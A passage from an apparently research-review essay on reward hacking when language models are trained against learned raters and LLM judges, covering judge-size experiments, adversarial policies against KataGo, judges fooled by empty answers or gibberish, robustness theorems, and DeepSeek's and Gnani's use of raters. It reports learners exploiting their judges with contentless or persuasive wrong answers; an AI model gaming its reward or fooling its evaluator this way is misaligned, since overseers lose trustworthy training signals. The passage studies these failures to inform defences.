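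A developer could easily have missed this failure. When the learners answered with the randomness used in training, their accuracy rose early on in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four cases Wang examined, the rise came mostly from the learner more consistently giving the answers that were already its most probable. The same happened with the gold-standard reward, so higher accuracy on sampled answers was not evidence that training with the judge had improved the learner's mathematics.

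### Stories, and raters smaller than their learners

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied larger models and short-story writing, a task with no correct answers. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and used it as the gold standard. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its labels to train raters with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some raters gave a verdict directly, and others reasoned in writing first.

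The learners had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step the learner wrote two stories for a prompt, the rater picked the better one, and the update made that story more probable relative to the other. This method is called online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). Every ten steps the experimenters saved a sample of the learner's stories, and the gold standard compared these samples to give each stage of each run an Elo rating. The table shows the average of each run's five best ratings.

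| Learner | Rater | Rater answers directly | Rater reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Using a rater larger than the learner helped. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter direct rater with the 14-billion one raised the same learner's score by 163 points, enough to win about 72% of comparisons. Among the raters that reasoned, increasing the size beyond 8 billion parameters brought no further benefit.

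But the best result in the table came from a rater half the size of its learner, which shows that a rater need not be larger than its learner for training to work well over about 450 steps. The result does not show that a larger learner is safer, since a larger learner also writes better stories to begin with. The small rater had also learned its preferences from a model four times the learner's size, an advantage that would be missing at the frontier.

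The best support for the gap account is the timing of the peaks. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning rater, the two smallest learners were still near their best at the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter learner peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. From step 320 to step 460, the 4-billion-parameter learner's gold-standard rating fell from 803 to 501, while the rating from its own rater kept rising. A more capable learner seemed to reach over-optimisation sooner against the same rater, as premise 4 requires.

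This conclusion is tentative. The 8-billion-parameter learner did not peak until step 450 with the direct rater of the same size, and each combination had only one run. Raychev and colleagues compared learners after equal numbers of steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence. A larger learner may have moved further per step, and the surviving KL records are not reliable enough to check this.

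### When the better judge is the worse teacher

Raters with higher static accuracy, meaning agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of story pairs, were usually the worse choice here. Raters that reasoned had higher static accuracy than direct raters at every size, but in seven of the eight matched comparisons, the direct rater of the same size produced the higher peak. Similarly, one reasoning rater trained a better learner when its static accuracy was 79.2% than it did later in its own training, when its accuracy had reached 82.3%.

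This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning delays exploitation. The two experiments differ in how the raters were trained and in their gold standards. Liu and colleagues' gold standard reasons before it scores, while the gold standard for the stories does not. In each experiment, the raters that worked most like the gold standard did best, perhaps because they shared its preferences, including its mistaken ones. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own result but did not test it.

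The stories themselves give reason to doubt the gold standard. When the 4-billion-parameter learner was at its best with the direct rater of its own size, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold standard rated these stories highly, though a reader who saw more than one would hardly call them good writing. When Raychev and colleagues asked another, much larger model to compare stories from the two types of rater, it preferred those from direct raters in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give. The ranking of the two types is therefore doubtful, but it is still clear that static accuracy failed to predict even the experiment's own gold standard.

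### A gap, or just a better rater?

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that sounds like the gap account. They trained a Qwen3 learner with 1.7 billion parameters on 3,000 mathematics problems, using LLM judges that did not see the reference answers, and tested the learner on five sets of competition problems. For some runs, they first trained the judge to tell right answers from wrong ones, using labels from gpt-oss-120b.

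| Judge | Trained to judge answers from | Learner's average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none (before training) | – | 35.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | – | 35.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | – | 38.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | the learner | 37.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 41.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | – | 41.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | a Qwen3 model with 8 billion | 40.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | a Llama model with 8 billion | 41.1 |
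| Qwen3, 32 billion | the learner | 43.4 |

Training improved the large judge's accuracy by about ten percentage points but barely improved the small judge's. Only the large judge's improvement helped the learner. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a sufficient "generator-verifier gap", meaning a judge well ahead of the learner, is essential.

But the learner is the same in every row, so the table shows only that a better judge produces a better learner, which both accounts predict. The small judge may have failed to improve because it was too weak to learn the task, regardless of the learner. To support the gap account, the experimenters would have to train a much stronger learner with the 32-billion-parameter judge and find that the benefit shrank.

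The third row is evidence that the judge need not be much smarter than the learner. Both started as the same model, and the learner still achieved 44% of the best gain. However, the judge could reason at length before giving its score, while the learner answered without a long reasoning phase during training. A developer can thus give a judge an effective lead by letting it use more computation on each answer, even when no larger model exists.

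The judge's size again did not predict the outcome. The learner did slightly better with the 32-billion-parameter judge than with gpt-oss-120b, and it did better with an untrained judge the same size as itself than with a Llama judge nearly five times as large.

### Skill at judging whom?

The last four rows of the table complicate the judge account as well. The three trained judges started from the same model and differed only in whose answers they were trained on. All three became more accurate at judging the kind of answers they had seen in training, but only the one trained on the learner's own answers was more useful than the untrained judge. The other two were slightly less useful. The differences are one to three points, so the exact order may not be reliable, but a rater's skill evidently depends on who wrote the answers.

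Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this dependence without reinforcement learning. They divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a strong, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, both written by the same model. For each group, they trained nine judges, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods.

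All nine judges trained on the weak group's answers were less accurate on the strong group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining from scratch on the strong group's answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points. With one method, Singh and colleagues trained the old judge further on new answers, which recovered between about half and three quarters of the loss.

The strong group's answers might be harder to judge or only unfamiliar, and the reverse test helps to tell which. Judges trained on the strong group's answers were also less accurate on the weak group's, in eight of nine cases. The average loss was 3.6 points from weak to strong and 1.6 points from strong to weak. If unfamiliarity lowers accuracy equally in both directions, and difficulty adds to the first loss and reduces the second by the same amount, then unfamiliarity accounts for about 2.6 points and difficulty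 for about 1.0. Part of that one point may come from the problems themselves, since problems that a strong model sometimes gets wrong tend to be hard.

On this evidence, a rater loses accuracy on a new learner mostly because the learner's answers are unfamiliar, and only a little because the learner is more capable. But these were ordinary answers, and reinforcement learning would go on to select the ones the rater gets wrong.

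### What "much smarter" can mean

These experiments don't support a rule that the rater must have some multiple of the learner's parameters. An OLMo judge 15 times the size of Wang's smaller learner ended up accepting 89% of that learner's wrong answers, while a Qwen judge five times the size of the larger learner accepted 54%. Static accuracy is a better measure than size, but selecting by it still gave the wrong rater in Raychev and colleagues' comparisons. The effect of the rater's own solving skill is largely untested, because Wang recorded that skill for only two of his judges.

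The rater's skill is best defined as its ability to judge the answers that this particular learner writes, including those it will write later in training. General ability and practice on the learner's answers both help a rater acquire that skill.

It is still unclear how much the learner's own ability matters. The comparisons by Gao and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it matters little, Wang's runs gave mixed results, and one series by Raychev and colleagues suggests that it matters a great deal. Wang also notes that testing two learner sizes cannot rule out a threshold, and cites experiments from 2022 in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt saw exploitation rise suddenly as agents became more capable. A learner's ability might have almost no effect until the rater can no longer follow its work, and a large effect after that.

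The experiments provide the least evidence on that second situation, in which the learner is clearly better at the task than a frozen rater and no stronger model has taught the rater what to prefer. In Wang's grid, the judge was at least about as able as its learner. Raychev and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to teach their small raters. Kenton and colleagues let a learner overtake its judge and saw faster exploitation when they weakened the judge further, but this comparison is again between judges, not learners.

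To supply the missing evidence, experiments would need to cover a grid of learners and raters that includes learners much more capable than their raters, and use a training recipe that works when the reward is true. The raters would have to learn from people or from their own practice, because no larger model exists at the frontier to supply the labels.

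## Why high ability does not make a system free of exploitable flaws

The experiments with language models do not settle whether a rater far more capable than its learner would be safe. Board games offer better evidence, because the strongest programs play far above human level and researchers can train opponents against them.

Benchmarks mostly measure a system's average ability, which is how well it does on the inputs it usually receives. Reinforcement learning depends more on worst-case reliability, which is how well the system does on inputs that a person or a training process has selected because the system fails on them. A single reward model error that the learner can trigger repeatedly may be enough to ruin a training run.

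### A superhuman Go program and its weak opponent

KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go in 2022. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It learned by playing against itself, which took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

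Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo. The set-up resembles training against a frozen rater, because KataGo's parameters stayed fixed while the adversary played it repeatedly, learning only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read its parameters. It began with random parameters and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

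The first adversary, trained with only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to end games too early. A hand-written rule stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A second adversary, trained against the patched version with 14% of KataGo's training compute, won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. This 2,400-fold increase in search cut the adversary's win rate by only a quarter.

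This adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's network misjudges the safety of these rings. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

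Amateurs can therefore handle positions in which a far stronger program loses. Nobody trained an adversary against an amateur whose play was held fixed, so this doesn't show that amateurs are harder to exploit in general.

### Defences that held until someone attacked them again

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was to train a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's original network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people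 blamed this for the misjudged rings.

The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defence.

| Defence | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
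| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row used a new strategy and needed 6% as much training compute as its victim. The others still relied on rings of stones, in variants that people find about equally easy to handle. KataGo apparently learned to handle the particular rings it had trained on, but not rings in general.

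The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version took less than 5% of that version's compute to train, but it won only 4% when KataGo had 4,096 visits. The adversary that still won 42% at 65,536 visits took 26%. Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversary took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, though their own collection did not.

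The comparison with language models has limits. A Go adversary only has to win, so it has no reason to play well if a trick works, whereas a language-model learner usually starts out giving reasonable answers and can often earn reward for good work. The adversary could also use KataGo's network to plan its moves, while a learner normally sees only scores. But Go should be a favourable case for the defender, because the rules are exact, the legal moves are few compared with the texts a learner could write, and KataGo trained from the start against an opponent trying to beat it.

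### Judges that accept empty answers

Language-model judges can fail on inputs that are easy for people. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this problem when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The learner's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that usually introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, accepted them even though it had the correct answers to compare them with.

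The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten contentless answers, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, on questions from five collections. The table lists each judge's false-positive rate on these answers and its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers. The worst case is the highest false-positive rate for any single contentless answer on any single collection.

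| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

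The two large open models judged more than 90% of ordinary answers correctly but accepted most of the empty ones. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen was less accurate than the larger Qwen model but accepted far fewer empty answers. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the share of empty answers accepted went up and down as model size increased. The 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest but was almost useless as a judge. The share rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

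Larger judges may do worse because they are more likely to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the answer in front of them, a weakness described in the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). A judge that does this may match its own solution to the reference and say "Yes" without examining the learner's answer. A test by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference, the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of more open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many such questions can't be judged without seeing them. Letting the judge reason in writing and take a majority vote over five attempts wasn't a reliable remedy either, since it lowered the large judge's average false-positive rate to 50.9%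 but raised the small one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers had a model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these as wrong. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on these examples and 160,000 ordinary judgements. The smaller one is in the last row of the table. Most of its improvement probably came from the ordinary judgements, since an earlier judge trained from the same model on those alone already had an average rate of 1.1%. The added examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. But this test used a fixed list of empty answers. The first two Go defences also did well against attacks that KataGo had practised on, but failed once an adversary could search for new ones.

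These rates can't be assumed to hold for the leading models of 2026, because the tests covered older models and developers have since had time to train against this widely discussed flaw. The 2026 experiments by Lyu and colleagues show that some judges still accept answers without mathematical content, but they did not use frontier judges. It is therefore unclear whether current frontier models still have this flaw, and even if it has been fixed, they could still have others.

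### What robustness costs in data and parameters

Two theorems about simpler systems help explain why a system can be accurate without being robust. In both, a system is robust if its output stays correct, or nearly the same, when someone slightly alters the input.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies how many examples a system needs. In a simple version of its set-up, every object has d measurements and belongs to one of two classes. One class has a typical pattern of +1s and −1s, the other has the opposite pattern, and each measurement also contains random noise with standard deviation σ, which grows with the fourth root of d.

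When σ = 15.8, a single measurement is almost worthless, but a million together are very informative. A classifier can use just one labelled example as a template, multiply each new measurement by the matching entry, and add up the results. It will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

An adversary who can shift each measurement by up to 0.5, about a thirtieth of the noise, can make the classifier get almost everything wrong. The template is mostly noise, so its entries are large, and the adversary can push each measurement in the direction that its entry makes most harmful. The million small shifts add up. Averaging n examples shrinks the template's noise by a factor of √n. The true pattern contributes 1 per measurement on average, and the adversary can take away 0.5 times the average size of a template entry. The classifier therefore needs entries with an average size below 2, which takes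 about 50 examples, or about 500 with 100 times as many measurements.

In a model studied by Schmidt and colleagues, one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy however large d, the number of measurements in each example, is. Robustness to altered measurements takes a number of examples that grows with √d, and they proved that no learning method can avoid this growth, apart from a logarithmic factor. The result depends on the kind of data, however. In a second model, where each measurement is +1 or −1, rounding the altered measurements to the nearer value removes the need for extra examples.

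Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, looked at the number of parameters instead. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples, each with d dimensions. Its steepness, or Lipschitz constant, is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. They proved that the steepness must be at least about

√(nd/p).

Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n examples of d dimensions each, but keeping the steepness near 1 takes about nd parameters. With 100,000 examples of 1,000 dimensions each, 100,000 parameters can fit the data, but the steepness will be about 32 or more. Keeping it near 1 takes about 100 million parameters.

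This theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, which means it has partly memorised errors. It also assumes that the inputs are spread out in a particular way across a high-dimensional space and that the parameters are not extremely large. The theorem gives only a minimum, so although a model with enough parameters can be smooth, ordinary training may still produce a steep one.

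Many of these assumptions don't hold for language-model raters. A learner can rewrite its whole answer, or leave it empty, instead of changing each part slightly. Raters are built from models already trained on vast amounts of text, so the labelled comparisons are only part of what they have learned from. Many are trained on each comparison only once or a few times and may never memorise the noise. A rater also needs to be reliable only on the answers its learner can reach, which is a weaker requirement than in either theorem. Developers therefore can't use the theorems to work out how much larger a rater should be or how many more comparisons it needs. The theorems do show that a system can be accurate with far fewer resources than it needs to be robust. If anything, Bubeck and Sellke's result supports using larger raters, provided that developers also train them to be robust.

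### If every helper can be fooled

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave, 2023) applies this kind of evidence to AI safety. FAR.AI, the research organisation that published the essay, also took part in both Go projects. The essay distinguishes the main system, which developers want to make safe, from helper systems, such as a rater, that train or check it. According to the essay, the danger depends on how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. The essay rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward as high risk because training aims to raise the score the helper gives. It rates imitating people as lower risk because the main system gains little by fooling anyone, but imitation also limits the system to about human performance.

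Gleave's best guess was that an adversary with moderate resources could exploit any existing machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. Defences had been studied longest in image recognition. After almost a decade of that work, one of the best methods with guaranteed protection classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, which unprotected systems had achieved four years earlier, and the guarantee covered only tiny alterations. Gleave allowed that a better outcome was possible, as in cryptography, where people broke ciphers for centuries before they designed some that have withstood decades of attack.

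A commenter on the essay objected that ordinary training on human feedback doesn't need a robust rater. If people keep judging the learner's latest answers and developers keep retraining the rater on those judgements, the rater only has to reflect people's preferences about the learner's current answers, not every possible answer. Each batch of judgements lets developers train a little further before they need the next. A rater that is easy to fool would then need more human judgements, and larger models seemed to need fewer.

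Gleave agreed up to a point, but thought that retraining the rater might take too many human judgements. If the rater learns a general lesson from each exploit that people catch, the number may be manageable. If people have to catch most exploits one at a time, the number could grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the rater and have people score the learner directly. He also doubted that this retraining would work better than deliberate training against attacks, after which other systems were still vulnerable.

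The Go experiments support parts of both positions. KataGo learned to resist each known attack with modest effort, as the commenter would expect, but its defences generalised poorly from one ring to the next, which is what worried Gleave. The experiments don't reproduce the commenter's scheme exactly, because each adversary could train for a long time against a fixed opponent. Developers who retrain the rater often enough might correct an error before the learner has exploited it very far. But this only works if someone recognises the exploits. The commenter explicitly assumed that the learner cannot fool the people giving feedback, and this assumption is weakest when the learner is more capable than they are.

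Gleave thought the main reason training on human feedback might not need a robust rater was that the KL penalty could be enough. But if developers want abilities the starting model lacks, he thought training would have to run much longer and move the learner further from that model. People could not supply enough fresh judgements, so the rater would have to resist exploitation on its own. Another commenter questioned whether such long training would be necessary. A model that predicts human writing well may have to be more capable than the writers, so light training might be enough to bring out superhuman abilities it already has. How long a rater must resist exploitation therefore depends partly on how much reinforcement learning has to teach the model rather than bring out.

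They also disagreed about how much harm a fooled rater would do. The commenter expected a somewhat less useful model, which companies would notice early and have good commercial reasons to fix. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily could produce a part of the model that works against its developers' interests. Later training might remove this part, or might only teach it to fool the training process better. Gleave offered no experiment showing which is more likely. The commenter's point about early detection is convincing for gibberish or empty answers, but less so for the persuasive wrong answers that Zhou's learners came to write.

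### A better property than "smarter"

Greater ability does help. KataGo was harder to beat when it searched more, and o1 had both the highest accuracy and the lowest false-positive rate of the general-purpose judges in the table. But if the only requirement were that the rater be smarter than its learner, KataGo would qualify to rate an adversary that beats it but loses to amateurs. The same requirement would favour the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge over the retrained 7-billion-parameter one, even though the smaller judge was slightly more accurate on VerifyBench and accepted almost no empty answers.

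Tseng and colleagues define robustness in ways that are closer to what a developer needs. One definition is how much compute it takes to train an adversary that beats the system. Another is whether the system makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid. A developer could apply the first to a rater by training a learner specifically to fool it and recording how many steps this takes. If the planned run is much shorter, the rater may be good enough even if the learner is better at the task. But this measurement gives only an upper limit on how hard the rater is to fool. A different learner, or another attempt with a different starting point, may find an exploit sooner, as the Go researchers repeatedly showed.

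## What the requirement costs when the learner is a frontier model

Before a developer can test how long a rater withstands a learner, it needs a candidate rater. A company training a model with 8 billion parameters can choose among many raters that are better at almost everything, but a company training the most capable model in the world has no smarter model to use.

### Why the chain of raters has to end

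If the company had a smarter model, that model would be the frontier model, and the company would want to train it too, with a rater that was smarter still. However long this chain is, it ends at a model with no smarter rater. If premise 4 held without exception, training that last model on a learned reward for long enough would go wrong. The last model must also have learned to judge from something other than a smarter rater, such as human labels, verifiable tasks or its pretraining text.

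A company could train one very large model and use it only as a rater, perhaps because it is too slow and expensive to sell. The models the company sells would then have a rater more capable than they are. But the company would give up the chance to improve its best model in the same way, and the rater would still need labels.

Below the frontier, the requirement is easy to meet but less important. A model strong enough to rate a small learner can usually also write answers for it to copy, and a learner trained by copying has no score to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek also trained smaller reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by having them imitate about 800,000 examples instead of using reinforcement learning. Its larger models had written most of those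 examples.

When the learner is a frontier model, a developer can still give the judge advantages other than greater ability. The judge can reason for longer than the learner, as in the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, or it can see a reference answer. When DeepSeek collected examples for R1, it had its older model V3 compare some of the answers with the correct ones. V3 did not have to solve the problems itself, but this method works only for problems with known answers.

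### The compute for a larger rater

Suppose a learner with N parameters writes an answer of T tokens. Reading or writing a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. The learner therefore needs about 2NT operations to write the answer and 6NT to train on it, or 8NT in total.

A rater with ten times as many parameters as the learner needs 20NT operations to read the answer once. If it then writes eight verdicts, each half as long as the answer, it produces 4T tokens, which takes another 80NT. The rater adds 100NT to the original 8NT, so the step takes 13.5 times as many operations as it would if rating required none.

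More generally, if the rater has r times the learner's parameters and writes k verdicts, each v times as long as the answer, then

cost multiple = 1 + r(1 + kv)/4.

| Rater's size relative to the learner | Verdicts per answer | Length of each verdict | Cost multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 | half the answer | 126 |
| 10 | 8 | half the answer | 13.5 |
| 10 | 1 | half the answer | 4.8 |
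| 10 | 1 | a few tokens | 3.5 |
| 1 | 8 | half the answer | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 8 | half the answer | 1.1 |

Most of the compute in the 13.5-fold case goes to writing the verdicts, so long tasks can take relatively little compute to rate. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens of code and commentary and the judge needs only 1,000 tokens per verdict, eight verdicts from a judge ten times larger than the agent give a multiple of 3.7. But a judge that uses so few tokens to assess so much work may miss a lot.

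The formula counts operations, not time, money or memory. Hardware processes existing text faster than it generates new text. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should be the number of active parameters, which is 37 billion for R1. All the parameters still have to be in memory, though, and a rater ten times larger than R1, built in the same proportions, would have 6.7 trillion.

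DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same project, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step. According to DeepSeek's published costs, this took about 101,000 processor-hours, or $202,000 at its assumed price of $2 an hour. Multiplying that cost by 13.5 gives $2.7 million.

Building the rater would have cost much more than running it. R1 started from a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Training a model with ten times the active parameters on the same text would take ten times as many. If each processor completed 400 trillion useful operations per second, that would be 23 million processor-hours, or $46 million at the same price. These estimates are rough, and rating takes a larger share of the budget as reinforcement learning runs get longer.

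### How DeepSeek limited its use of raters

DeepSeek is one developer that has dealt with the lack of a smarter rater. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used verifiable rewards wherever it could. For everything else, it trained a reward model from V3's own checkpoints, so the rater and the learner had the same origin. The reward model's training data included the reasoning behind each score, which DeepSeek said helped reduce exploitation.

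DeepSeek used no reward models when it trained R1 on mathematics, coding and logic. It had seen learners exploit them in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken more compute and complicated the process. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with rule-based rewards alone.

No fixed rule can decide whether a reply is helpful, so DeepSeek built a reward model to judge helpfulness. It had the same architecture as R1, with an added layer that output a score, and was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared. DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair four times with the answers in random order, kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset. The reward model was therefore as large as its learner, but its training comparisons came from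 V3, which was much weaker at mathematics. V3 solved 39% of the AIME problems, while R1 was already solving 78% before its last stage of training.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that with longer use the learner could exploit them. In one example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness model's reward kept rising while the learner's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

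The short exposure seems to have gone well. During the last stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. But the stage also included rule-based rewards for reasoning, so the gains can't all be attributed to the reward models. AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

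*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different approach, which drops reward models that output only a score. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek wrote rubrics and trained the same network both to answer and to judge the answers. The rater is therefore the same size as the learner, 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) in the larger V4 model, and should improve along with it.

DeepSeek claims that this makes scoring highly robust because the judge can use all of the model's reasoning ability, but it doesn't support the claim with a measurement of exploitation. Zhou's experiment is a reason for caution, because a model trained on its own verdicts accepted more and more answers without becoming more accurate. However, Zhou's judge was a much smaller model, and Zhou did not train it to judge.

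For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models. It then had the final model generate answers and trained it to match the probabilities that more than ten of the specialists gave to each token. This second step does not optimize for a judge's score, but if a specialist had learned to exploit its judge, the final model could still copy that behavior.

### Karpathy's estimate

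DeepSeek is only one company, and others publish less about their training. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called AI laboratories "fairly closed" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said many of them were trying to use LLM judges to score partial solutions. In his view, such judges are "gameable", so training against one might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

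Karpathy gave an example from mathematics training in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The learner's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. A developer can add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy expected the new judge to have other flaws of the same kind. He thought repeated retraining would probably make the flaws harder to find, though he wasn't sure.

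Karpathy's numbers are too pessimistic as a general rule. DeepSeek used preference rewards for 400 steps, and the medical learner that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge kept nearly all of its HealthBench gain through step 450. Steps also differ in size, from 64 answers in Wang's runs to 512 in DeepSeek's. The experiments fit much better with his underlying claim that training will eventually expose errors in a frozen judge.

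### Gains and losses in an Indic model

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, by Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) at the Indian company Gnani.AI, describes in more detail what training against a judge can do. Their learner has about 32 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active. They trained it for general helpfulness in English and Indian languages, in an experiment that did not become part of the released model.

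Gnani's judge has 26 billion parameters, with 4 billion active, so it was about as large as the learner. Most of its training examples came from pairs of answers that Google's Gemini Flash had compared. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for judges, it scored 90.8, against 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Gnani could use preferences from another company's model because it was not working at the frontier. It had not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

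Raj and colleagues also found a way to rank answers with fewer judgements. The learner wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements. The researchers instead arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare each one with its two neighbours, which took 16. Each answer was shown first in one comparison and second in the other, so a preference for either position cancelled out.

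The table shows how the learner's scores had changed after 20 steps.

| Test | Change in points |
| --- | --- |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +13.2 |
| Broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | +5.8 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| Translation (FLORES-IN) | −17 |
| Finding a short answer in a passage (four tests) | −24 to −38 |

The gains in programming, science and mathematics are encouraging for judge-based training, because questions in these subjects have known answers and the judge was not given them. Part of the improvement may be that the learner left fewer answers empty or unfinished.

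The losses in the last row look worse than they are because these tests expect a bare phrase, and the learner had begun to put it in a full sentence, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens. The right phrase appeared about as often as before, but the scoring penalised the extra words. Translation, however, did get worse. In translations into English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the learner often copied the original text.

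The Gnani team tried to prevent such damage by taking 30% of the prompts from mathematics and multiple-choice problems with a fixed check. This failed for a reason that matters more as learners improve. If the learner solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 answers are right or all are wrong is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

The chance that every answer in a group gets the same reward is 0.003% when the learner passes the check 50% of the time, but 44% when it passes 95% of the time. The learner can't learn from a group with no differences in reward, so the training software discarded such groups. This removed between 35% and 49% of the checked groups but none of the judged ones, because the judge always had to pick a winner. As a result, the intended mix of 70% judged and 30% checked prompts became roughly 80% and 20%. Unless a developer keeps adding harder problems, the checks lose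 influence to the judge as the learner gets better.

The team had more success with a later repair, which trained the damaged learner to match the token probabilities of the version from before judge training. This recovered 81% of the losses on six tests and kept all of the MMLU-Pro gain and about three quarters of the gains in code and mathematics, but it lowered scores on some other tests by a few points.

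### Knowing when to stop

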